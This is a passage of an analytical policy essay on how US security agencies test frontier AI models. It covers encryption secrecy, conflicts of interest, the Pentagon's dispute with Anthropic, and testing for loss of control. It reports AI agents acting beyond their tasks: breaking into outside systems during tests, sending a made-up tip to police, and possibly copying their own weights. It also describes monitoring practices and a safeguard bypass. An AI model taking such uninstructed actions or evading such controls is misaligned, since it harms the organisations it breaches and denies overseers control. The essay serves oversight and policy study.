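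A secret can also be stolen. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company, according to former officials who spoke to the Washington Post. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Hospitals suffered because they needed more time to install the patch.

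### Whether to pause the research

Officials' fear of theft is also the main argument for the pause they reportedly requested. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. If American companies can't protect everything they discover, each new discovery may also help an adversary.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argued against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports coordination between the companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and careful disclosure of threats to systems in use. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within a few laboratories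 or one country. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement, summarising her view as that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP took this as an apparent sign that the companies were still running their tests.

Both companies have a commercial interest in continuing, and Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument is still sound for independent discovery, since a pause in San Francisco does not slow a laboratory in Beijing that does its own research. It is weaker for theft, because a laboratory that relies on stolen results slows down when there is nothing new to steal.

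Suppose that each month a rival has a 10% chance of making a discovery alone and a 2% chance of stealing it. The chance that the rival still lacks it after six months is (0.9 × 0.98)^6, or 47%. If pausing removed all the risk of theft, this would rise to only 53%. If the two risks were swapped, pausing would raise it from 47% to 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a pause helps much more if officials are right that theft is the larger danger.

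A pause only prevents new discoveries. The existing findings remain on the companies' computers, where only better security can protect them. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have tightened security and restricted access. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping people develop new attacks. These measures address theft and misuse directly, and they still allow the companies to find the next weakness before an adversary does.

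A voluntary pause also works only if every leading developer takes part. If each of three companies has an 80% chance of complying, all three comply only about half the time. VandeHei said it is unclear whether all the developers took part, which is therefore a serious qualification. If officials know, they haven't told the public.

### The confused warnings

Because the government didn't say what had prompted its warning, others guessed. Otto connected it with Anthropic's published papers. So did Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which also quoted a security company executive who thought a rumour about a broken standard had prompted the warning. The joint statement later said the findings behind the warning were unrelated to the papers.

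Leaving this mistake uncorrected was harmful, even for three days. Anthropic's papers had slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of the newer standards, but the secret findings concerned older encryption. Someone who thought the papers had prompted the warning could reasonably have put off adopting the newer standards, when the government wanted people to adopt them faster. One sentence saying that the newer standards were unaffected would have prevented this, and OpenAI and Anthropic published that sentence on 5 December without revealing a method.

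People disagree about whether the earlier secrecy over the papers made things worse. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes a critic who called it shameful to keep the papers secret for weeks and cause needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blames the commentators who wouldn't wait. She says cryptographers set up a group to give calm advice, and the public took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe.

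Both have a point, but the papers were far easier to deal with once they were out. Independent experts had already read them and could say within hours what they did and didn't affect, while nobody outside the briefings could give the same reassurance about the secret findings. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and member of the new group, told NPR that people using the best AI models to try to break encryption "should be encouraged". However, the critic quoted by thezvi was judging a discovery that turned out to be harmless in practice. Publishing in full would have been a worse idea for weaknesses in encryption that people use now.

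Eurasia Review suggests handling such cases with short, dated statements that separate what is known, what remains confidential and what people should do. It gives the example of an asteroid that astronomers thought in February 2025 might hit the Earth in 2032. The European Space Agency published an estimate of 2.8%, then a revised estimate of 0.001% a week later as observations improved. This is harder with encryption because outsiders can't check the findings. But a dated notice in September could have said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some older encryption, that the newer standards were unaffected and that the details were confidential.

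### The report of rejected models

VandeHei also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it isn't entirely clear why officials keep it hidden.

The article gives no model, company, date, number or source for the claim. The best support for it is the export-control directive of June 2026, after which Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those two models fit the words "pulled back", but that episode is public, so it can't confirm that there were others. The reported pause request suggests that officials make demands in private, but it concerned a line of research rather than a model, and at least one company may have ignored it. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic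 describe close consultation with the government on what to disclose but mention no rejected model.

It is also unclear what "rejected" means. EO 14409 gives the NSA no power to block a release, so officials may have used export controls again. Or they may have told a company that they would be unhappy to see a model released, and the company may have changed its plans. In that case, the company and the government could honestly disagree about whether the government had rejected the model. The claim is plausible and comes from a reporter with good access, but so far it is a single sentence with no supporting evidence.

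If this is true, the government has been more careful than its critics assume. Quiet pressure can also work faster than a formal order. A company that would fight a public ban in court may accept a private request to wait a month, especially if publicity would alarm its investors or attract thieves to the model. VandeHei approves of the cooperation over encryption, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

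Outsiders can't safely rely on restraint they can't see. A hospital that assumes the NSA will stop dangerous models has no way to find out if the agency missed one, if the developer refused to wait, or if a new official stopped asking. Companies can't tell whether officials treat their competitors the same way, and a company that suspects unequal treatment has less reason to cooperate. Informal pressure also works only on developers that want to stay on good terms with the US government, which excludes most foreign ones.

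The government could publish some of this information without describing any model. The law already requires yearly figures from the procedure for software flaws. According to an unclassified report for fiscal 2023, which named no flaws, agencies disclosed 39 of them, including 10 after reconsidering earlier decisions. A similar count of the models that officials examined, delayed and rejected would show Congress and the public whether VandeHei's "several" means two or twenty, and whether the number falls to zero.

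## Can a government that buys and uses the models also judge them?

The officials who examine unreleased models work for a government that also wants to use them. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, runs frontier models on its classified networks and has orders to deploy newer ones quickly. This creates conflicts of interest for both the agency and the developer when a model is tested. An agency that wants a model's capabilities may tolerate its risks, and a developer that depends on the agency's contracts or goodwill may not contest a finding it believes is wrong.

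Even an honest official will find a borderline result more acceptable after promising a general the model by a set date.

How far an agency's judgement strays probably depends on who would suffer if the model did harm. Suppose that using a model is worth *B* to the agency, that the expected harm to everyone is *H*, and that a share *a* of this harm falls on the agency itself. An agency that considers only its own interests will accept the model whenever

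*B* > *a* × *H*

If a model's benefit to the agency (*B*) is 10, its total harm (*H*) is 30, and the share of that harm that falls on the agency (*a*) is one fifth, the agency expects to gain 10 and lose 6. It therefore accepts a model whose total harm is three times the agency's benefit, which it would refuse if all the harm fell on the agency. The share can be negative, because an agency that spies on people benefits from weaknesses in their computers.

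### What the Defense Department bought

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, after giving OpenAI one of the same size in June. The companies were to build prototypes, especially of AI agents, for combat, intelligence and office work.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. OpenAI and xAI reached agreements for classified networks in February 2026. By September, military users of Maven, an intelligence-analysis system that runs on Palantir software, were comparing the suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said these users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT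 much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Another official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems.

Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). So the hacking skill that the NSA must measure as a danger under EO 14409 is also something its parent department has been buying.

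### NSPM-11

In the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Trump ordered the security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so that they could get new models from several suppliers faster. He also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum, which had made the civilian institute the developers' main contact in government.

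The NSA has to help with both adoption and testing. Its Director must work with other agencies to set up exchanges for sharing models and data. He and the Director of National Intelligence must also submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

Under NSPM-11, agencies must make sure no company can switch off or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

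A developer could reasonably worry that holding a model back for more safety work would count against it, though nothing in the text says so. The policies also include respect for privacy and civil liberties, so in principle a company could lose its contracts for helping with unlawful surveillance. But the agencies that want the models decide what counts as a pattern. The privacy group EPIC considers the civil-liberties language lip service, as it wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

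### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon had cut off one supplier, Anthropic. In September 2025, the Pentagon had insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company later raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

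On 27 February, after talks broke down, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The department gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

The government argues that officials who answer to an elected president should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, and that a supplier with a veto would take part of that decision away from them. The America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief on the government's side in the Washington appeal, argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The appeals court found that Anthropic's restrictions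 had already stopped Claude from doing things that government users asked for, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company had been open about its limits and that the Pentagon could buy something else, at the hearing covered in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety with a label normally reserved for companies from hostile countries. The government's behaviour gave this argument some support. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology days before the designation, and that officials later kept discussing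 sensitive uses of Mythos with the company.

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
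| Main reason | The government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech | Training Claude to refuse tasks "manipulates" the product, whatever the motive |

The Washington majority said it did not disagree with the California decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Washington case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Kevin Frazier also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when, in his view, Congress's own words point to a narrower range of threats (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

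The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude, although the Washington ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Samuel Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

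### What the dispute shows about testing

The Pentagon considered a model risky if it might refuse an order. Katsas accepted its worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Someone worried about surveillance would see some of the same refusals as a safeguard. Both views can be right because they concern different victims, but a customer will naturally give more weight to the failure that would hurt its own people.

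The case is also a rare public example of a security department assessing the risk of a particular developer's AI. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Judge Rita Lin, in California, found the assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of how the technology worked, which Anthropic could have cleared up if the department had let it respond. She found that Anthropic had no back door into models running on national security systems. The Washington majority saw "ample support" for the department's conclusion and thought an earlier hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind. The judges could disagree about this because they could read the assessment. EO 14409 gives a developer no such appeal if it disputes the NSA's finding on a covered model.

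Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million. If Anthropic's figure is roughly right, the government has more power over developers through its ability to stop others from buying from them than through its own purchases.

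The risk of a costly quarrel could easily keep a company from disputing a mistaken test result. To use invented numbers, suppose the result would cost a developer $50 million in delays. Disputing it has a 50% chance of success, but also a 5% chance of provoking a quarrel that costs $2 billion. The expected gain is $25 million and the expected loss is $100 million, so the developer says nothing. Outsiders would not learn of a real case.

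There is some evidence the other way. Anthropic did speak up, sued twice and won once. Its dispute was also about contract terms, so a company might still be able to argue about a test without starting a similar dispute. And OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, a developer can insist on similar limits and keep the business. Enforcement may explain why the two companies fared differently, because the Washington majority stressed that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its limits through training.

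Companies may also find it harder to take complaints to Congress. Trump has told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks for information about their government work, according to a news item carried with Defense Daily's *Amentum Wins $5.2 Billion ICBM Engineering Contract*.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, a week after NSPM-11, a different department issued an export-control directive. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had been out for three days, and to stop foreign nationals from using them in the United States or abroad. Reuters saw the letter, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

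Anthropic described the evidence as a way to bypass one of Fable's safeguards, which was meant to stop people from using the model to find software flaws for attacks. The company had seen the bypass demonstrated and said it turned up only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

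The more than 100 security specialists and executives who wrote to the government about Mythos asked it to lift the order. They included people from Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, and argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The Commerce Department ended the shutdown by lifting the controls on 30 June, but this did not settle who had been right about the bypass.

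Intelligence agencies had been working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the government restricted the newest version anyway, which counts against the simplest form of the conflict-of-interest argument. But the order as written applied only to foreign nationals. If Anthropic had been able to tell which users those were, American agencies could have kept using the models, so officials weren't choosing to give up much themselves.

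The order also came nine days after the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Nothing public shows that the dispute influenced Lutnick, but a government fighting a company in court will have trouble persuading outsiders that it judged the company's product on the merits.

The effect on other developers may matter more. A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a company would volunteer for testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and the government acted on them so aggressively. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, expected companies to spend their time "competing for political favors". The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

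### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has given one agency conflicting jobs before. Under a 1954 law, the Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and protected the public from its hazards.

In June 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that they didn't know enough to be sure that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe for the public. The Commission allowed construction two months later and at first refused to release the report. In response, Congress required the Commission in 1957 to publish such reports. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

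The Commission also kept quiet about a 1964–65 study of the worst accident a reactor could have. The study updated an earlier estimate and got much worse results, partly because the newer reactors were larger. The papers came out only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue. By then the Commission had held long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, where engineers from its own laboratories questioned whether its safety rules were strict enough.

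Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. It gave the regulation of nuclear power to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and weapons and research to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

Defenders of the old arrangement can point out that no accident at a commercial reactor killed a member of the public while the Commission existed. And even after the split, a presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

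The comparison with AI is imperfect because the Commission could refuse a licence, which EO 14409 doesn't let the NSA do, and the NSA doesn't promote AI companies' products to the public. But in all three cases the Commission's experts found the problems, and its leaders had the reports and a reason not to publish them. A security agency under orders to spread frontier models could be in the same position. A government AI project would resemble the Commission more closely.

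### Dual_EC_DRBG

The conflict remains when a civilian agency is in charge but depends on the security agency's expertise. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, learned this from a standard for generating random numbers.

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that approved four ways of producing them. The NSA had promoted one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was slower than the others.

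Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. It also stores a secret number, *s*. To produce a random number, it adds *Q* to itself *s* times to get the point *sQ*, and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate. It then calculates *sP* to get the next secret number.

Working backwards from *sQ* to *s* is practically impossible. But suppose somebody knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Then

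*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

Someone who knows *d* can take one output, try about 65,000 possibilities for its missing digits, and multiply the resulting point by *d*. This gives the generator's next secret number, from which they can calculate every number it will produce afterwards.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, pointed this out in August 2007. Whoever chose the points could have known *d*, though they didn't accuse anyone of knowing it. NIST kept the generator in its standard anyway. In September 2013, newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had written the standard and planted a weakness in it. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and later removed it.

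The NSA has never admitted planting a back door. Its research director wrote in 2015 that it should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found that it could contain one. Experts who reviewed NIST's work in 2014 thought NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. They told NIST to hire enough cryptographers to judge the NSA's advice and reject it if necessary.

The weakness also helped people other than the NSA. In 2012 intruders changed the value of *Q* in Juniper Networks firewalls, which enabled them to decrypt customers' traffic. The company didn't discover the change until 2015.

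The NSA doesn't always weaken what it advises on. In the 1970s it helped with DES, an encryption standard that used a cipher developed by IBM. The design turned out to resist an attack that IBM had kept secret, but the NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every key.

With frontier models, the NSA could be similarly tempted to use the software flaws a model finds for spying before the software's maker can fix them. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this with a model it tested under EO 14409. But outsiders found the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG by reading a published standard, and NIST still took six years to act. Outsiders can't read the NSA's benchmark. CAISI would also find it hard to challenge the NSA on cyber questions if it had to borrow NSA experts to understand the results.

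### The risks a customer has reason to test for

Defenders of the security agencies argue, with good reason, that the military has stronger motives than most regulators to test a model hard, because a soldier who relies on a bad product may die, while a regulator that approves one gets criticised. The dispute with Anthropic supports this, since the Pentagon worried a great deal about whether Claude would work when it was needed. In NSPM-11, Trump also told the agencies to make sure their AI is reliable and that they can monitor and correct it.

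A government can more easily judge the models it buys if it has several suppliers. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, and an agency with three good models can reject one and still have two to use. But having alternatives also makes it easier to drop a supplier that argues with the agency.

The reply is convincing when the agency would suffer most of the harm, so that *a* is close to 1. It gets weaker as more of the harm falls on other people.

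| Risk | Who suffers most | Does using the model give the agency a reason to test for this? |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails during an operation | The agency and its troops | Yes, a strong one |
| The model leaks secrets or a supplier disables it | The agency | Yes, a strong one |
| Criminals use the public version to attack hospitals | Hospitals and patients | Only a weak one |
| The model finds flaws in widely used software | Everyone who uses the software | Yes, but also a reason to keep the flaws secret |
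| Officials use the model for unlawful surveillance | The people they watch | No |

The NSA has another reason to care about hospitals, because protecting American networks is part of its mission. How much it cares in a particular case depends on how it weighs that job against spying, and much of that weighing is secret.

An agency in a hurry can test models badly, even for the risks in the first two rows. If Lin is right, the Pentagon misunderstood the technology it was assessing, even though it had strong reason to get the assessment right.

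Unlawful surveillance is the hardest case because the people testing a model may work for the agency conducting the surveillance. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing such surveillance. An inspector general or an outside assessor would have to check that they do.

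## Do security agencies test for loss of control?

An agency that runs a model on its own networks has a strong reason to want it to follow instructions, so one might expect the NSA to test new models for loss of control. Some researchers rank this risk first because people may get no chance to correct it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and argues that emergency plans could reduce the danger.

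The NSA may be testing for this in secret, but EO 14409 asks it only about hacking.

### What the order measures

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", and the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), never mentions whether a model follows its instructions. Section 4 comes closest, because it requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". That covers a criminal who sends an agent to steal hospital records, but it offers little help if the hospital's own agent breaks into another system without being told to.

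Breaking Defense (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of whether a model could be "a dangerously powerful tool for hackers", which assumes that a person is using it. Campus Technology and Semafor also mention only cybersecurity in their reports on the August framework, though its unpublished text could cover more.

Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned "system autonomy" to the civilian institute, but EO 14409 doesn't assign it to anyone. NSPM-11's instruction to monitor and correct AI applies to the systems that the security agencies use themselves.

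### Ability and behaviour

Suppose a hospital asks a model to tidy up its patient records, and the software denies the model access to a file. A capability test measures whether the model could break in. Loss of control depends on whether it would break in without being asked. Two models with the same hacking score could respond differently, one by reporting the problem and the other by attacking the software.

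Some unauthorised actions need no hacking skill, so a model could fail every question in the NSA's benchmark and still take them. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and it went unnoticed for 72 days.

Ability does limit how much damage a disobedient model can do. A model that can't find software flaws is less likely to get out of a well-built test environment, so a low score on the benchmark is partly reassuring. A high score means that the model's behaviour matters a great deal, but officials can't tell from the score how the model will behave.

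Ability and behaviour are also easy to confuse in test results. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its assignment more often than its predecessor did. The institute counted only completed attacks, so the increase could come from greater skill, greater willingness, or both. Counting failed attempts as well would help to separate the two.

Behaviour is harder to measure than capability, which a single successful break-in can prove. The worst actions may be very rare, so a hundred obedient runs don't prove that a model will always obey. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three cases, or about one in 47,000, in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. At that rate, a tester would have only a 2% chance of seeing a case in 1,000 runs, and would need about 141,000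 runs for a 95% chance. The models may be much more willing than this rate suggests, since most of the runs probably gave them no route to a real system.

The two kinds of test also need different versions of the model. Hacking tests use a version with its safeguards off. A test of behaviour needs the version people will use, with its normal safeguards and tools, doing ordinary work in which breaking the rules would be convenient.

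### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that directly address loss of control, for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the controls that keep people in charge. A near-miss is an event that didn't compromise either but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

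"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. If an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, that isn't a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include moving machinery without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments.

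Much of the advice addresses the risk that agents will disobey. Developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should watch for agents copying their own weights or running where nobody monitors them, and keep the logs where the agents can't access them. After an incident during training, they should avoid corrections that reward the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. The company's own senior leaders decide whether the risk is low enough to restart.

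The practices also set out whom a developer should tell:

| Who should hear | What the developer should tell them |
|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems the agent compromised or exploited | What happened, with timelines and transcripts for their security staff |
| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever the law already requires about cyber incidents |
| CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Voluntarily, control incidents and near-misses, with an explanation of the agent's unsanctioned actions |
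| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The last row follows The Vanguard USA, which stays close to the agencies' wording. The National Law Review summarises the advice more narrowly, as telling the public "when and where required". The difference matters because few laws would require a company to announce that its agent had sent a false tip.

The practices are good evidence that people at the NSA understand loss of control, but weaker evidence that the NSA tests for it, because they are guidance for developers and don't commit any agency to examining a model. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to NIST, the practices draw on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards. NIST would naturally mention its own centre, but the statement suggests that at least some of the relevant testing experience is civilian.

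The public may also never hear of incidents that developers voluntarily report to the government. One recipient of these reports is an intelligence agency, and the other, CAISI, now publishes little and has about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Broadband Breakfast. Developers can also decide that telling the public isn't "appropriate".

NIST is considering an addition to its main guide on incident response that would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Depending on how Congress defines "security incident", the bill might not cover a loss-of-control incident that involves no security breach.

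### How the incidents of 2026 became known

The public learned about the year's unauthorised agent behaviour mainly from the companies whose agents were responsible, and partly from victims, journalists and outside evaluators.

| Whose agents | Who discovered the incident | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI later linked it to its own agents; METR and Redwood Research published an analysis |
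| Anthropic's, in three cases | Anthropic, when it reviewed old test runs | Anthropic announced them |
| Meta's, at another company | Unclear | Meta disclosed it, and The Information reported on it |
| Google's, at three companies | Unclear | Google confirmed it after roughly four months |
| UK AISI's own test agents | UK AISI's security team | UK AISI published a report |

Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune in early August that Meta was the third major developer to disclose such a breach. None of the incidents in the table is known to have become public through the classified channel. The NSA may have heard about some of them first, since a company could report an incident privately before disclosing it publicly. But if only classified testers had known, the victims would have depended on an official deciding to warn them.

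Victims can't be relied on to notice for themselves. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. Evidence can also be lost if victims are told late. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so one told after 84 days would have six days left to save them, and after a delay as long as Google's the logs would already be gone.

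Nobody knows how many incidents there were. The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates the real number at over 80. About half reached an outside party. Such totals don't measure the number of separate failures, since the testing company Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario.

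This record supports openness, but it also shows that openness depended heavily on the companies' goodwill. They chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't tell what they left out. A government body that received every report could publish a more complete count than any company, even if it kept the technical details secret.

### The case for open replication

Supporters of open research can argue that secrecy damages the study of AI behaviour more than the study of hacking. The result usually shows whether a model broke into a computer, but judging whether an action was unauthorised takes more interpretation. In one test, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that happened to share its name with a fictional target, and which the model treated as part of the exercise. This could be a loss of control or an honest mistake in a badly built test. Someone who has only the tester's verdict can't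 judge which description fits better.

Results also vary from run to run. Participants at a NIST workshop in May discussed how an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, a laboratory that tries ten runs has a 35% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A secret laboratory can solve this by doing more runs, but that doesn't help if the test itself is faulty, for example because the model recognises the simulation and behaves better than usual. Somebody then has to build a different test and see whether the behaviour appears again, which people in open research can do without a clearance or an invitation.

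Secrecy is also less useful in loss-of-control testing than in weapons testing, because a scenario that tests whether a model will exceed its task doesn't teach anyone to build a bomb. Testers still have good reason to withhold some scenarios, since a model might learn to behave well only in the tests it recognises, but they can do that without classifying them. If an incident record describes an unrepaired software flaw, testers can remove that part or delay publication until the flaw is patched.

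### Experience with insiders

Defenders of the agencies can reply that spy services have spent decades guarding against trusted people who turn against them. The services give staff only the access they need, keep records that staff can't alter, and plant decoys to expose snooping. The October practices apply the same methods to AI agents. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that the NSA had also joined CISA and allied agencies in listing "behavioral misalignment" among the dangers of AI agents and advising organisations not to give agents broad access to sensitive systems. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models.

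This experience should help the agencies contain a model, although Snowden and the Shadow Brokers both got secrets out of the NSA. Some of it won't transfer, because an employee can fear prison or losing a career, and the agency usually has time to investigate a suspect. An AI agent may have thousands of copies running at once, and participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. But testers can put a model through the same temptation thousands of times, which they can't do with an employee.

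Containing a model also doesn't show how it behaves. Tight security at the NSA could stop a model that ignores instructions from doing harm there, but it wouldn't protect a hospital that bought the same model with ordinary safeguards. For that, someone needs to have tested whether the model follows instructions under conditions like the hospital's.

### Evidence that would help

The agencies could show that they test for loss of control without revealing any of their tests. The White House could publish a sentence in the framework saying that officials check whether models take actions without being instructed to. CAISI and the NSA could publish yearly counts of the models they tested this way, and of the control incidents and near-misses that developers reported to them.

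Developers could provide evidence too, because they see what the testers ask for. If the NSA wants only a version of a model without safeguards, it is probably testing what the model can do. If it also asks for the finished product, with its usual tools and records of its reasoning, it is more likely to be studying how the model behaves. If its nondisclosure terms allowed, a company could mention such a test in its system card, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with UK AISI's work.

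Officials' reasons for their decisions would be especially informative. If they rejected any of the models VandeHei mentions because it ignored instructions, rather than because it was good at hacking, the classified channel would be covering more than the order requires.

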